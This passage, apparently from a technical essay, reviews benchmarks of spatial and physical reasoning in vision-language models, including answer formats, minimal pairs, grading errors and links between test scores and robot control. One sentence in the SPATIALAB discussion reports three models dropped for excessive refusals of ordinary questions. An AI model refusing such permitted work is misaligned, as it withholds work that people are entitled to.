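The most drastic change to the options is to remove them. *SPATIALAB* (Wasi, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,400 questions about real photographs, and models can answer each question with or without options. The photographs show about 21 objects each on average, more than half of them partly hidden. The questions cover six skills: relative position, depth and occlusion (what is in front of or hidden by what), orientation, size and scale, navigation, and 3D geometry. In the multiple-choice version, a model returns the number of one of four options. In the free version, it writes two to four sentences, which Gemini 2.5 Flash marks right or wrong against a reference answer.

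Scores dropped by about 23 points on average when the options went away. Wasi and colleagues take this as a sign that multiple choice alone can overestimate practical spatial ability. Adjusting for guessing changes the picture considerably:

| | Multiple choice | Adjusted for guessing | Free answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.6% | 83.4% | 64.9% |
| InternVL3.5-72B | 54.9% | 39.9% | 23.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 54.3% | 39.1% | 40.9% |
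| o4-mini | 53.2% | 37.6% | 37.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3% | 31.1% | 30.9% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 30.5% | 7.3% | 18.6% |

Lucky guesses can explain the whole drop for GPT-5-mini, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The match is partly a coincidence, because models can also guess correctly without options. For example, some questions ask whether a clear path exists, which has only two possible answers. Still, it's hard to argue that the options helped these models much beyond letting them guess.

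InternVL3.5-72B had the best multiple-choice score, but without the options its score fell 16.5 points more than guessing explains. Either it depended on the options to find the answer or it wrote answers that the grader rejected. Llama 3.2 11B did much better without options than its adjusted score would suggest, so the format itself probably lowered its multiple-choice score.

In the first row, people scored 22.6 points lower without the options, and guessing accounts for about 4 of those points. A likely reason for the rest is that the options had shown people what kind of answer the question writer wanted. A mug can be on the desk, beside the laptop and behind the lamp at once, and a person who writes "on the desk" will lose the mark if the reference answer is "behind the lamp". Models must lose marks this way too. GPT-5-mini gets 62% of the human score with options and 63% without them,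 whereas InternVL3.5-72B drops from 63% to 36%.

Two other features of the test complicate the comparison. Wasi and colleagues capped multiple-choice output at 10 tokens but allowed 1,200 for free answers, which is enough for some reasoning. They also left three models out of the multiple-choice test because of excessive refusals, which they attribute to the models' training. But one of the three, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, is designed to reason before it answers, and it could not have reasoned much in 10 tokens.

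Scores fell most in depth and occlusion, by about 24.6 points, and least in 3D geometry, by about 19.9. The drops in the other four skills were between 23 and 24 points. The paper's own summary differs because the headings in its appendix table of drops are one column out of place. As a result, it reports that 3D geometry had the largest drop. It also reports a correlation of 0.99 between the drop in navigation and the overall drop, but the column labeled navigation is the overall drop. People's scores fell by similar amounts, from 20.2 points in 3D geometry to 24.9 in navigation, so there is little evidence that the format hides a weakness in any one skill.

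Wasi and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on 40% of the questions and tested it on the rest. Its multiple-choice score rose from 25.6% to 36.6%, but its free-answer score rose only from 34.4% to 35.5%. There is reason for caution in concluding that the model learned to take multiple-choice tests, because the starting scores don't match the main results, where the same model gets 41.4% with options and 12.9% without. Something other than the training evidently differed between the two experiments, perhaps the way the evaluators loaded the model or read its answers.

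### Counting blocks

A simpler task shows how much a poorly designed list of options can inflate accuracy. Twelve open models were given two opposite views of an object made of 10 to 15 blocks and had to state the number of blocks. They then answered the same question with five options in ascending order, with the correct one always third. Accuracy rose by 39.0 points on average, and Qwen3.5-27B went from 39.8% to 91.8%.

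If Qwen3.5-27B had kept its right answers and guessed on the others, it would have reached about 52%. The other 40 points of its score must have come from the layout or from the numbers listed as options. The listed numbers can help because a model that estimates 13 blocks can correct itself if the options include 12 but not 13. Shuffling the options would separate the two causes.

Without the images, Gemma4-31B scored 100% because it chose the third option every time, and the third option was always correct. Adding the images lowered its score to 78.0%. This layout was deliberate, and any careful developer would shuffle the options, but a set of physics questions that lists numerical options in ascending order could have a weaker form of the same fault.

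A constant answer can do well in any format, including free response, when the correct answers fall within a narrow range. With neither images nor options, GLM-4.6V-Flash answered "10" every time and got 34.0% of the block counts right. With the images, it got 22.2%.

A set of single questions can also miss failures that a composite question about the same objects reveals. On whether an object fits into a given container, the best model scored 91.6% and a group of 30 volunteers scored 73.3%. On whether any column is taller than a given height, the best model scored 90.0% and the volunteers 63.3%, although always giving the more common answer would score 77%. The composite question asks how many blocks there are of each color and gives credit only if every count is right. The best model scored 7.2% on it, while 28 of the 30 volunteers (93.3%) answered correctly, each for a single object.

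The strict all-or-nothing rule isn't the main reason for the low scores. On average, the open models got only 32.5% of the individual counts right for the colors that were present. Asking about one color at a time, which makes the answer much shorter, raised this to just 33.2%. Qwen3.5-27B did much better with a flat picture of the same blocks as separate tiles. It got 52.4% of the full answers right, compared with 3.0% for the 3D views, and most of its remaining errors came from calling one gold block yellow. So it can count colored things and list the counts, but it has trouble doing this from two views of a solid object.

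It would be difficult to turn the color question into fair multiple choice. Suppose the key is "3 red, 2 blue, 4 green", and each distractor changes one number:

- 2 red, 2 blue, 4 green
- 3 red, 1 blue, 4 green
- 3 red, 2 blue, 5 green

A reader who takes the most common number for each color gets 3, 2 and 4, the correct answer, without looking at anything but the options. Distractors that change every number avoid this, but then a model needs to count only one color to find the answer.

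Scoring related questions separately can also hide contradictions between a model's answers. After training on 800 similar objects, Qwen3.5-27B gave the full color counts correctly 68.6% of the time. The counts also determine which colors are most common, but when asked that from the images, the model was right only 35.0% of the time. Given its own counts as text, it was right 74.2% of the time. Even on objects where it had counted every color correctly, it answered correctly from the images only 40.8% of the time. An ordinary test would record one good score and one poor one without showing that the model fails to use information it can work out, which is a serious fault in a robot that has to act on what it has just seen.

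### Checking free answers against a reference

If answer options cause this much trouble, evaluators need another cheap way to grade. One candidate is what Chandak and colleagues call answer matching, in which a second model checks a free-form answer against the reference. The second model only has to decide whether the two answers mean the same thing, and doesn't have to solve the problem. This differs from the more familiar practice of asking a model to judge an answer without a reference.

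To measure how well the method works, they used hard problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, because a program can check those answers exactly. They graded Qwen2.5-7B's answers in several ways and compared each with the program's verdicts. Their measure of agreement is Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

| Grading method | Agreement (π) |
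|---|---|
| Matching by DeepSeek V3 | 0.98 |
| Matching by Qwen3 1.7B | 0.97 |
| Judging by DeepSeek V3 without a reference | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |

The second row matters most for reducing compute. A model with 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run almost anywhere, beats one hundreds of times larger when only the smaller model sees the reference.

A π of 0.26 means that a correct choice on a multiple-choice problem is a poor predictor of whether the model can solve the same problem without options. Of the disagreements, 85% were problems that the model got right only with the options. If a model could solve half the problems and guessed among four options on the rest, π would be about 0.75, so guessing alone does not explain the low agreement. The options must have helped in other ways, for example by letting the model try each one in the equation or notice that it had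 made a mistake.

The answer format can affect how models rank, which weakens the usual reply to such findings, that a flawed test can still rank models correctly. Chandak and colleagues report that several models change rank significantly when free answers replace multiple choice, and that tests which look nearly solved have more room for improvement than they seem to. On SpatiaLab, InternVL3.5-72B ranks first with answer options, but at least eleven other models score higher without them.

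### When a list of options is the better test

Answer matching works only if the question is specific enough to have a single correct answer, however it is worded. Chandak and colleagues filtered their questions for this and suggest rewriting others. Many operations questions would fail that filter. A competent pilot could answer the harbor question from UAVBench_MCQ in many good ways that don't match the reference. Listing the options at least narrows the question to which of the seven is best, which a pilot can argue about. People scored lower on SpatiaLab without the options, which suggests that this problem is common even with questions about simple photographs.

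A reference answer is also unsuitable for problems with many correct answers, such as finding a route around a building. A program can instead check the route for collisions and length. Chandak and colleagues make the same point with an example from mathematics, where it is easier to check whether a graph has a required property than to compare it with a reference graph.

Grading free answers also introduces errors. On 240 SpatiaLab answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the majority of three human graders 88% of the time overall, but only 71% of the time on size and scale. Errors like these narrow the gaps between models' scores. If a grader rejects 12% of correct answers and accepts 12% of wrong ones, a model that deserves 10% receives about 20%, and one that deserves 65% receives about 61%. Gemini 2.5 Flash also graded its own answers in that comparison, a conflict of interest that doesn't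 arise when multiple-choice answers are scored against a key. The better agreement on mathematics may not carry over to descriptions of where things are.

When Ma and colleagues removed the options and asked for a one-word direction, the models still favored certain words, though different ones than when they had options.

Multiple-choice questions are most justified when the system being tested will choose from a list in practice, as many operators and some robot planners do. For a delivery drone that can continue, return or land, a three-option question is close to the actual decision, and a free-form answer would be of no use. The evaluator should then use the drone's complete list, word for word, and test all six orders. A model that guesses at random each time would answer correctly in all six orders on about one question in 700.

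## Tests that change the physical situation but not the format

To expose a model that always picks the larger of two objects as the closer one, a test needs a second scene in which the smaller object is closer, with the same question and options. Changing the options won't expose this error.

### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair consists of two nearly identical scenes with the same question and opposite correct answers. *V-JEPA-LM* (Kim, Kim and Choi, 2026) makes some of its pairs by playing a video backward. In one example, the options are "closing rice cooker" and "opening rice cooker". Reversing the clip reverses the correct answer, but the kitchen, the person and the cooker stay the same, so recognizing the objects doesn't help.

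A model earns credit for a pair only by getting both scenes right. With two options, a random guesser does that 1/2 × 1/2 = 25% of the time. A model that gives the same answer to both scenes gets exactly one right, so it scores 0%. Scoring each scene separately would give both models 50%.

If a model answers a fraction a of the single scenes correctly, and a is at least one half, its pair score lies between 2a − 1 and a. A model with 70% accuracy could therefore have a pair score anywhere from 40% (if every mistake is in a different pair) to 70% (if the model always gets both scenes in a pair right or both wrong). If its mistakes fell at random, its pair score would be 49%.

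A score far below chance on single questions usually points to unreadable answers, like those of the models cut off after 16 tokens. On pairs, it may instead mean that the model kept giving the same answer to both questions. Unreadable answers also lower pair scores more than single-question scores. If a model is always right but a random 10% of its answers are unreadable, it scores 90% on single questions and only 81% on pairs.

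The braking-drone question is easy to turn into a pair. If the drone can brake at only 2.5 m/s² instead of 5, the stopping distance rises from 22.5 m to 225/5 = 45 m, which is already one of the options. A model that likes decimal points, or remembers the original question, gets the first version right and the second wrong. (A careful writer would add 90 m to the list, because forgetting the factor of two now gives that answer.)

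### Pairs of videos

*A Shortcut-Aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea on a large scale. Its benchmark, MVP, has 55,000 multiple-choice questions about videos from nine collections, including first-person recordings, robots handling objects, and scenes from psychological tests of intuitive physics. People got 92.9% of the pairs right, compared with 40.2% for the best open model and 25% for chance.

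Part of that gap comes from the scoring rule. If mistakes fell at random, 40.2% of pairs would correspond to about 63% of single videos, and the human score to about 96%. If the model often gave the same answer to both videos in a pair, it could have answered as many as 70% of single videos correctly. Scoring each video separately would have produced a mediocre score without showing how often the model failed to tell two different events apart.

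According to Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard*, software paired the videos automatically. Some pairs could therefore be faulty, but the human score suggests that few are, since a wrong answer key would usually lower people's scores too. The model result is less useful today because it dates from June 2025 and covers only open models.

### Possible and impossible events

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) uses sets of four videos instead of pairs. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path, with or without a brick in its way, and either keeps going straight or changes course. The model has to decide whether each video is physically possible.

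| | Ball goes straight on | Ball changes course |
|---|---|---|
| Brick in the way | Impossible | Possible |
| No brick | Possible | Impossible |

A model can't find the answer from the brick or the ball's path alone. If it calls every change of course impossible, it gets two of the four videos right, and it gets the same score if it calls every video with a brick impossible. It has to consider both. It also has to remember what was there, because in every scene part of this information is hidden when something blocks the view or the camera moves away and back.

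On the 1,012 main videos, the best language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 55.6% and GPT-4o scored 53.8%, far below the 96.4% that people scored. V-JEPA 2, a video model that makes predictions without using language, did slightly better, at 57.5%. Bordes and colleagues tested it by measuring its prediction error, on the assumption that an impossible event should be harder to predict.

These are scores on single videos, so always answering "possible" gets 50%. They are also biased upward, because Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run. With pure guessing, the best of twelve independent runs would average about 52.6%, slightly above the 52.3% that Qwen-VL 2.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro each scored. Gemini 2.5 Flash probably had some real ability, since it also scored 56.1% on 344 held-out videos, on which it was run only once.

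The human score also overstates how accurate a single person is, because it is a majority vote of three people per video. If their mistakes were independent, each person would have been right about 89% of the time, which is still far above the models.

The drop from the original IntPhys test may be more informative than the gap. An earlier V-JEPA model scored 98.3% on the original, which had plain scenes, and 53.8% on the new version. Both tests involve objects that vanish or pass through each other. The model had evidently learned a much narrower rule, or it lost track of the objects when the scenes became more complicated. A reader who saw only the first score could reasonably have concluded that it had learned that objects are solid and permanent.

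### When the picture contradicts expectation

Matched scenes can also differ in whether they fit everyday expectation. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) presents ViLP, which has 300 questions with three images each. One image fits expectation and the other two contradict it. In an invented example, the question is which way the smoke from a chimney is going, and the images show it rising, sinking and blowing sideways. A model that answers from expectation gets the first image right and the other two wrong.

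ViLP's main score counts only the 600 images that contradict expectation. People scored 98.3%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, scored 70%. Most other commercial models scored below 60%. Those models are several generations old, so the scores are evidence that the problem existed, but not that it still does.

*From Priors to Perception* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) did something similar with video and scored it in pairs. In one video of a pair, a ball knocks over some dominoes. In the other, the ball rolls past and the dominoes stay up, or they fall without being touched. On 168 test pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 32.7% and GPT-4o 31.0%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. VideoLLaMA3-7B, a small open model, scored 13.7%. Models were much more accurate on the expected events than on the unexpected ones, so they must have given the expected answer twice in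 many of the pairs they lost.

Scores vary widely between categories, which the averages don't show. GPT-4o got none of the pairs right in which an object appears or vanishes, but 80% of those in which an object turns into something else. The categories are small (that 80% is probably eight pairs out of ten), but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. It may arise partly because a transformed object, such as a dog that becomes a sheep, is still visible afterward in its new form, while a vanished object is not.

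Zhao and colleagues took the expected event in each pair from an existing video and used an edited or AI-generated version of it for the unexpected one. A model that could spot editing might therefore get both right without using any physics. Three experts checked the pairs for unintended cues, but a model may pick up traces that people can't see. This weakness matters most for the models that the researchers trained on 660 further pairs, which raised VideoLLaMA3-7B from 13.7% to 41.7%. They report that the improvement carries over to IntPhys 2, where the same software renders the possible and impossible videos, so spotting edits can't explain all of it.

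### Results for newer models

On still images, the best current models match or outperform people. *FlowBench* (2026) asks about spatial relations after an imagined motion, which changes the answers to only some of the questions. On real images, GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than people in every category. On simulated images, people were more accurate than all the models that had no special training. These comparisons are rough because the people and the models answered different subsets of the questions.

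In *FlowBench*, people answered 84% of the questions correctly when the motion left the answer unchanged and 68.5% when it changed the answer. On depth-order questions where the motion changed the answer, they got 54% right, and every mistake was the answer that had been correct before the motion. These people surely know that moving an object can put it behind another one, so keeping the old answer across a pair is weak evidence that a person or model lacks the concept.

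Hidden properties are harder for models than visible ones. *PhysMind* (2026) reports results on pairs of scenes from Physion++ in which the objects start in the same places but differ in a property, such as friction, that the model has to infer from their motion. GPT-5.5 got both scenes right in 22.4% of the pairs, about the same as random guessing (22.9%). PhysMind, a system that turns the video into a simulation and runs it, got both right in 27.1% of the pairs and was correct on 59.6% of the single scenes. It must therefore have got exactly one scene right in 2 × (59.6 − 27.1) = 65% of the pairs. If the answers are yes or no, it gave the same answer to both scenes in those pairs, a failure that the single-scene accuracy alone would not show.

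Models that generate video do even worse. In *The Flip Test* (2026), 11 of them generated video from pairs of nearly identical starting frames that should lead to opposite outcomes. The scoring is the same, although the test isn't multiple choice. No model got more than 5.3% of the simulated pairs right. On average, the models produced the same outcome for both frames in 89% of the pairs that judges could score clearly. Even if they got the direction right in half of the remaining 11%, they would score only about 5.5%.

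### Changing a word problem

Altering a text problem is easier than altering a video, and the result doesn't depend on the model's ability to interpret images. Some changes should affect the answer, like the weaker brakes on the drone, while others shouldn't. Giving the speed as 54 km/h instead of 15 m/s leaves the stopping distance at 22.5 m, but a model that doesn't convert the units gets 54²/10 = 292 m. Mentioning that the drone is painted red should also make no difference. A good test needs both kinds of change, because a model that treats every new detail as important would do well on the first kind and badly on the second.

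A lower score on altered problems can come from errors in the new answer key, so the key needs checking before the drop is attributed to the model. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), physicists examined answers marked wrong on six physics benchmarks. Most of the cases they examined were faults in the benchmarks, such as incorrect reference solutions or ambiguous questions. After corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, though some of that increase comes from excluding flawed questions instead of repairing them. If experts make this many mistakes when writing original problems, a program that swaps the numbers in thousands of them could easily make more. For example, it might produce a problem in which a drone needs 60 m to stop in a corridor 40 m long.

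Trick questions are the closest thing to a long-running test of irrelevant details. SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice text questions, some of them about objects in space and time. Nine people averaged 83.7% and Claude Fable scored 81.9%, but a two-point gap means little with only nine people. The team has crossed out a statement on its website that people outperformed every tested model.

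*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models stay correct when an easy question changes slightly. The exam has 544 questions in families of four. Three questions in each family vary the wording, objects or layout of the original (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The five best models got 96% to 98% on a single try. When they had to answer every question in a family correctly on every try, their average fell to 85.8%. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 92.4%.

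This drop is smaller than it looks. A model that is right 97% of the time and makes mistakes at random gets four answers in a row right 89% of the time (0.97⁴). Occasional mistakes could therefore explain most of the drop, without the variations causing any particular difficulty. Such mistakes are still a problem for a robot that does the same job all day.

The exam also has little to do with multiple-choice physics. Only 16 of the 544 questions are in the category for everyday physical reasoning, and the two examples in the paper (counting the mugs without steam and listing the colors of letters in a neon sign) ask for a written answer. More relevantly, visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and letting the models reason longer helped much less with visual perception than with text.

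### Misreading the scene or misunderstanding the physics

When a model fails a minimal pair, it may lack the physical concept, or it may not have seen the difference between the scenes. Developers can't tell which from the pair score, but it matters to them because a better camera or video encoder would help only with the second problem.

IntPhys 2 shows how easily perception errors get mixed up with false beliefs about physics. Gemini's interface takes only one frame per second from a video, and the videos last about 10 seconds, so Bordes and colleagues had to stretch them to give it enough frames. Otherwise, a ball might have passed through a brick between two frames. Most models got worse with more frames, so missing frames can't fully explain the errors, but a model that handles long inputs badly may also lose the evidence. On a small extra set, models sometimes changed their answers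 between copies of a scene that differed only in details like drifting clouds, which looks more like unstable perception than a false belief about physics.

One way to separate the two is to make the scene easier to see without changing the physics. *PhysMind* did this for Physion++ by coloring the two important objects throughout the video, in case models had lost track of them. Gemini 3 Flash improved modestly overall and gained 28 points on pairs in friction scenes, while three other models barely changed. Poor tracking was thus part of the problem for Gemini 3 Flash, but apparently not for the others. The block-counting test took the same approach by replacing two views of a solid object with a flat picture of its blocks.

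An even simpler test is to ask directly about the decisive detail. In a small trial by Zhao and colleagues, VideoLLaMA3 described a collision between the ball and the dominoes that never happened. When given a single frame and asked about the positions, it correctly reported a gap. Training it on physics questions made the error worse, because it then used correct physical concepts to describe the nonexistent collision more elaborately. In this case, the model could detect the gap and had the relevant physical concepts, but it still failed because it answered according to what usually happens. *Grounding Video Reasoning in Physical Signals* (Osmanli, Cheng and Gong, 2026) builds such checks into the test by asking when and where an event happens as well as what it is.

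A developer can also replace the scene with a description. If a model succeeds with an accurate description but fails with the video, the problem is probably perception. *Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this test in training. The model describes an image, then answers the question from its own description, and earns a reward if the answer is right. As with the written descriptions of the MindCube photographs, a failure may only mean that the description left out a necessary detail.

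Probes give the most precise results. Kim and colleagues asked a model to compare the speed of two copies of the same clip, with three possible answers, so chance accuracy was 33.3%. They then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to read the speed from different stages of two models, one trained on ordinary captions and questions and one also trained on altered clips, such as reversed or sped-up videos.

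| Stage | Ordinary training | With altered clips |
|---|---|---|
| Video encoder (classifier) | 86.7% | 86.8% |
| Link between encoder and language model (classifier) | 83.5% | 91.2% |
| Late language-model layers (classifier) | about 47–54% | about 96% |
| The model's own answer | 33.7% | 92.8% |

After ordinary training, the model answered at chance, although its encoder had captured the speed quite well. It gave the same answer to a clip and its altered version 89% of the time. Someone who saw only the answers might have blamed the encoder and replaced it needlessly. The encoder was at fault when Kim and colleagues used SigLIP, which processes each frame separately. No stage of that model got above 40% at the same point in training, with or without the altered clips.

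The classifier results show that speed can be recovered from the encoder's output, which is not the same as having a concept of speed, and comparing playback speeds is very different from predicting a collision. But training on the altered clips also raised the model's score on speed questions about natural videos by 62.9 points in a separate test, so the model learned more than how to answer one type of question.

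These results suggest that a model can fail because it doesn't use the evidence it has, as well as because it lacks the concept or misperceives the scene. This happened with both VideoLLaMA3 and Kim and colleagues' model, much as other models distinguished left from behind internally but still answered "behind". Training can fix this failure, but in a robot that has to act before then, it is as dangerous as blindness.

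### Using pairs to repair ordinary tests

Minimal pairs address several of the complaints about multiple choice and are still easy to grade. A model given only the options, or the question without the scene, has the same input for both members of a pair. If it gives the same answer each time, it scores 0%, however many cues the options contain. *CausalSpatial* and VSI-Bench could both use minimal pairs, since programs already generate many of their questions.

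Drone questions also suit this kind of test. Suppose a delivery drone has 80 watt-hours of battery left above its required reserve and draws 500 watts at an airspeed of 14 m/s. It is 6 km from its base, and the customer is too far to reach. The answer options are to continue, return to base or land at the emergency site below.

With a headwind of 2 m/s on the way back, its ground speed is 12 m/s and it gets home in 500 seconds using 69 watt-hours, so it should return. With a headwind of 6 m/s, its ground speed is only 8 m/s and the trip would take 750 seconds and 104 watt-hours, so it should land. The two questions differ only in wind speed, and a program can calculate both answers. A model must get both right to earn credit, so one that always picks the cautious option earns none. With three options per question, random guessing gets both right 1/9 of the time, or 11%.

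Because the question is in text, a failure can't come from misreading an image. To test image reading separately, the developer could show the wind speed on an instrument display in a photograph. If the model gets the text pairs right and the photograph pairs wrong, it is having trouble reading the display.

Pairs don't remove every shortcut. In this example, a model could learn that strong wind means "land" without calculating anything. To prevent this, a test can include pairs in which the drone should return despite strong wind because the base is close. With a 6 m/s headwind and the base 3 km away, it needs only 52 watt-hours to get back.

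## Whether higher scores go with better robot control

A model that gets both headwind questions right has done two calculations correctly, which leaves open whether it could fly the drone. Researchers have looked for a link between answering and acting in two ways. They have turned several vision-language models (VLMs) into robot controllers by the same recipe, to see whether the models that answer best also control best. They have also trained one model on questions about robots and their surroundings, to see whether its control improves. Either way, the model learns to move the robot from recorded demonstrations before the control test. (Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs are Native Action Models*, skipped that step and had VLMs control a real arm directly, which is a different kind of test.)

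### Nine models with the same controller

Robot systems usually differ in several ways at once, including the vision-language model (VLM), the module that produces the movements, the training data and the cameras. When one robot does better than another, it is therefore hard to tell how much the VLM contributed. *VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared nine VLMs with 1.7 to 31 billion parameters, keeping everything else the same.

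Each VLM receives one camera image, an instruction such as "pick up cube", and an extra token called an action query. After the model processes these together, a small network converts its internal state at the action query into the arm's next few movements. Training adjusts the whole model to match the movements in recorded demonstrations. The new parts make up less than 1% of the parameters, so nearly all of the controller is the VLM.

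Zhang and colleagues withheld the robot's joint positions, because a model could otherwise learn the movements from them without using the image. They also avoided a popular but more complicated type of action module. Repeated runs of one system with such a module, from the same starting position, had varied in success by up to 20 points either way.

They trained and tested every model separately for three simulators:

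- In Calvin, the robot trains in three tabletop scenes and works in a fourth that looks different. It attempts 1,000 sequences of five tasks, and the score is the average number of tasks it completes per sequence.
- In SimplerEnv, the robot trains on recordings of a real arm but works in simulation. It makes 24 attempts at each of four tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate.
- In Libero, it makes 50 attempts at each of ten long tasks.

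| Model | Calvin (out of 5) | SimplerEnv | Libero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3VL-2B | 4.14 | 49.0% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3VL-30B-A3B | 4.08 | 44.8% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 4.06 | 46.8% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3VL-8B | 4.04 | 58.3% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3VL-4B | 3.94 | 56.3% | 44.4% |
| Qwen2.5VL-3B | 3.86 | 48.0% | 43.0% |
| PaliGemma-1 | 3.51 | 55.3% | 44.2% |
| PaliGemma-2 | 3.41 | 57.3% | 46.2% |
| KosMos-2 | 3.10 | 60.4% | 55.0% |

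The correlation between question-answering scores and control was 0.84 on Calvin, −0.36 on SimplerEnv and −0.19 on Libero. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a VLM's general abilities poorly predict how well it will control a robot.

The Calvin correlation is less reliable than it looks. For the six Qwen models, the question score is an average over 18 benchmarks, including MMMU, MMStar and VSI-Bench. These mix multiple choice with other formats, such as marking a described object in an image. The other three models aren't built to answer general questions, so Zhang and colleagues took their results on specialized tasks and scaled them down. KosMos-2's score comes entirely from marking objects. These three models also have the lowest Calvin scores, so the correlation depends heavily on a rough estimate of how well they answer questions. Among the Qwen models, the smallest did best.

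The lack of correlation on the other two simulators is also weak evidence, because the control scores barely separate the models. With 24 attempts per task, each SimplerEnv score has a margin of error of about 7 points either way from chance alone, and the nine scores span only 16 points. KosMos-2 ranks first because it stacked cubes in 7 of 24 attempts, while no other model succeeded more than once. On the other three tasks, it would rank fifth. On Libero, seven of the nine models scored between 43.0% and 46.8%, and no question score could predict such small differences, which are within the margin of error.

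The nine models are also similar because they all learned from huge collections of images and text. When Zhang and colleagues skipped that stage and trained the same networks on robot data alone, Qwen2.5VL-3B completed 1.38 Calvin tasks per sequence instead of 3.86, and its SimplerEnv success fell from 48% to 16%. A network without that stage would presumably fail any question test too, so a comparison that included such networks would find a strong correlation between question scores and robot control. A very low question score may therefore be a good reason to reject a model, even if the scores can't rank the decent ones.

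The models may be hard to rank partly because robot training changes the part that matters most, the image encoder. When Zhang and colleagues kept the encoder fixed during robot training, Qwen2.5VL-7B's score on Calvin fell from 4.06 to 2.82 and PaliGemma-1's fell from 3.51 to 0.50. Keeping the word representations fixed made little difference. An encoder that was good enough for answering questions evidently needed further training to control a robot arm. A question score from before robot training therefore reflects a different version of the encoder from the one in the finished robot.

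### Which skills go with control

An average over 18 benchmarks could hide a link between robot control and one particular skill. *RoboBench* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) looked for such links using 6,092 questions about robots handling objects. It compared control only with scores on the 1,895 multiple-choice questions, which makes it the most relevant evidence on the format itself. The other questions mostly ask for plans. Leaving them out was probably wise, since GPT-5.4 scored 73.7% on the main planning test without the images and 70.9% with them.

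The table gives the correlations across eight VLMs. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least that strong if the skill and control were unrelated.

| Skill in the questions | Calvin | p | Libero | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing the robot type and camera view | 0.63 | 0.10 | −0.07 | 0.87 |
| Properties and uses of objects | 0.88 | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Space, time and causes in a scene | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.88 |
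| Where to grasp and how to move | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| Where the robot's base should stand | 0.08 | 0.86 | −0.68 | 0.06 |
| Diagnosing errors in a movement | −0.06 | 0.89 | −0.26 | 0.54 |

Luo and colleagues think this suggests that different robot tasks depend on different skills. Calvin requires long sequences of tasks in an unfamiliar scene, where a robot that misidentifies an object early will also fail the later tasks. They suggest that Libero depends more on precise contact with objects. If they are right, a developer could choose a VLM by its score on the skill the job needs.

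That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the data can't support it. One reason is that this is not an independent replication. The eight models are those of Zhang and colleagues without KosMos-2, and all sixteen control scores match theirs after rounding, so only the question scores are new.

The strongest result also comes from a difference between model families. On the object questions, the two PaliGemma models scored 17% and 18%, while the six Qwen models scored between 41% and 52%. GPT-5.4 got about 27% on these questions without any images, so the PaliGemmas may have had trouble with the question format as well as with the objects. The PaliGemmas also did worse on Calvin. Without them, the correlation drops from 0.88 to −0.23 for object questions and from 0.83 to −0.03 for scene questions, so the data don't help a developer choose between two Qwen models.

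Across the same eight models, SimplerEnv results have a correlation of −0.38 with scores on the object questions. Luo and colleagues did not include this additional check.

The Libero result for grasping and movement holds without Qwen3VL-2B, the one model that did much better on Libero than the others (the correlation is then 0.71). But the eight question scores lie between 17% and 28%, and GPT-5.4 without images gets about 26%, which Luo and colleagues describe as close to random. Most of these models were therefore guessing, or nearly so, and the differences between their scores are weak evidence of differences in skill.

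The question scores may also be unstable. On the 98 questions about where the base should stand, Qwen3VL-8B gets 22 right (22.4%) in the main results but 32 right (32.7%) in the appendix used for the correlations. That ten-point difference is large when most of the models being compared are within 15 points of each other.

### How little eight models can settle

Even with perfect measurements, eight models would leave a correlation very uncertain. The usual way to calculate a confidence interval converts the correlation r into

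z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)),

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n models. For r = 0.7 and n = 8, z is 0.867 and the standard error is 0.447. The 95% interval for z runs from 0.867 − 1.96 × 0.447 = −0.01 to 0.867 + 1.96 × 0.447 = 1.74. Converting back gives a correlation between −0.01 and 0.94. An observed correlation of 0.7 is therefore compatible with no relation at all and with an almost perfect one.

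The same calculation for the nine models that Zhang and colleagues tested gives intervals of 0.39 to 0.97 on Calvin, −0.83 to 0.40 on SimplerEnv and −0.76 to 0.54 on Libero. Their results therefore don't rule out a moderate positive correlation on any of the three. With 30 models, an observed correlation of 0.7 would have an interval of 0.45 to 0.85, which would be worth acting on.

These intervals are still too narrow, because the formula treats the models as independent and most of them are Qwen models with similar training. Among twelve correlations, one below p = 0.05 would also be unsurprising even if no skill were related to control. A strict correction for the number of comparisons lowers the threshold to 0.05/12, or about 0.004. Only the correlation between object questions and Calvin performance passes it, and that correlation reverses without the PaliGemmas.

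An earlier study of self-driving cars, *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla et al., 2018), compared how well models predicted the steering in recorded drives with how well they drove in a simulator. Two models with the same prediction error could differ dramatically in how they drove. A low average error can include a few large mistakes at critical moments. Choosing the recordings and the error measure more carefully strengthened the correlation, so the recorded tests still had some value. Answering a multiple-choice question about driving is one step further from driving than predicting a steering angle, which is a reason to expect a weaker link. AgentDrive would be well suited to measuring this link because its scenarios exist both as multiple-choice questions and as simulator runs.

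### Training on questions first

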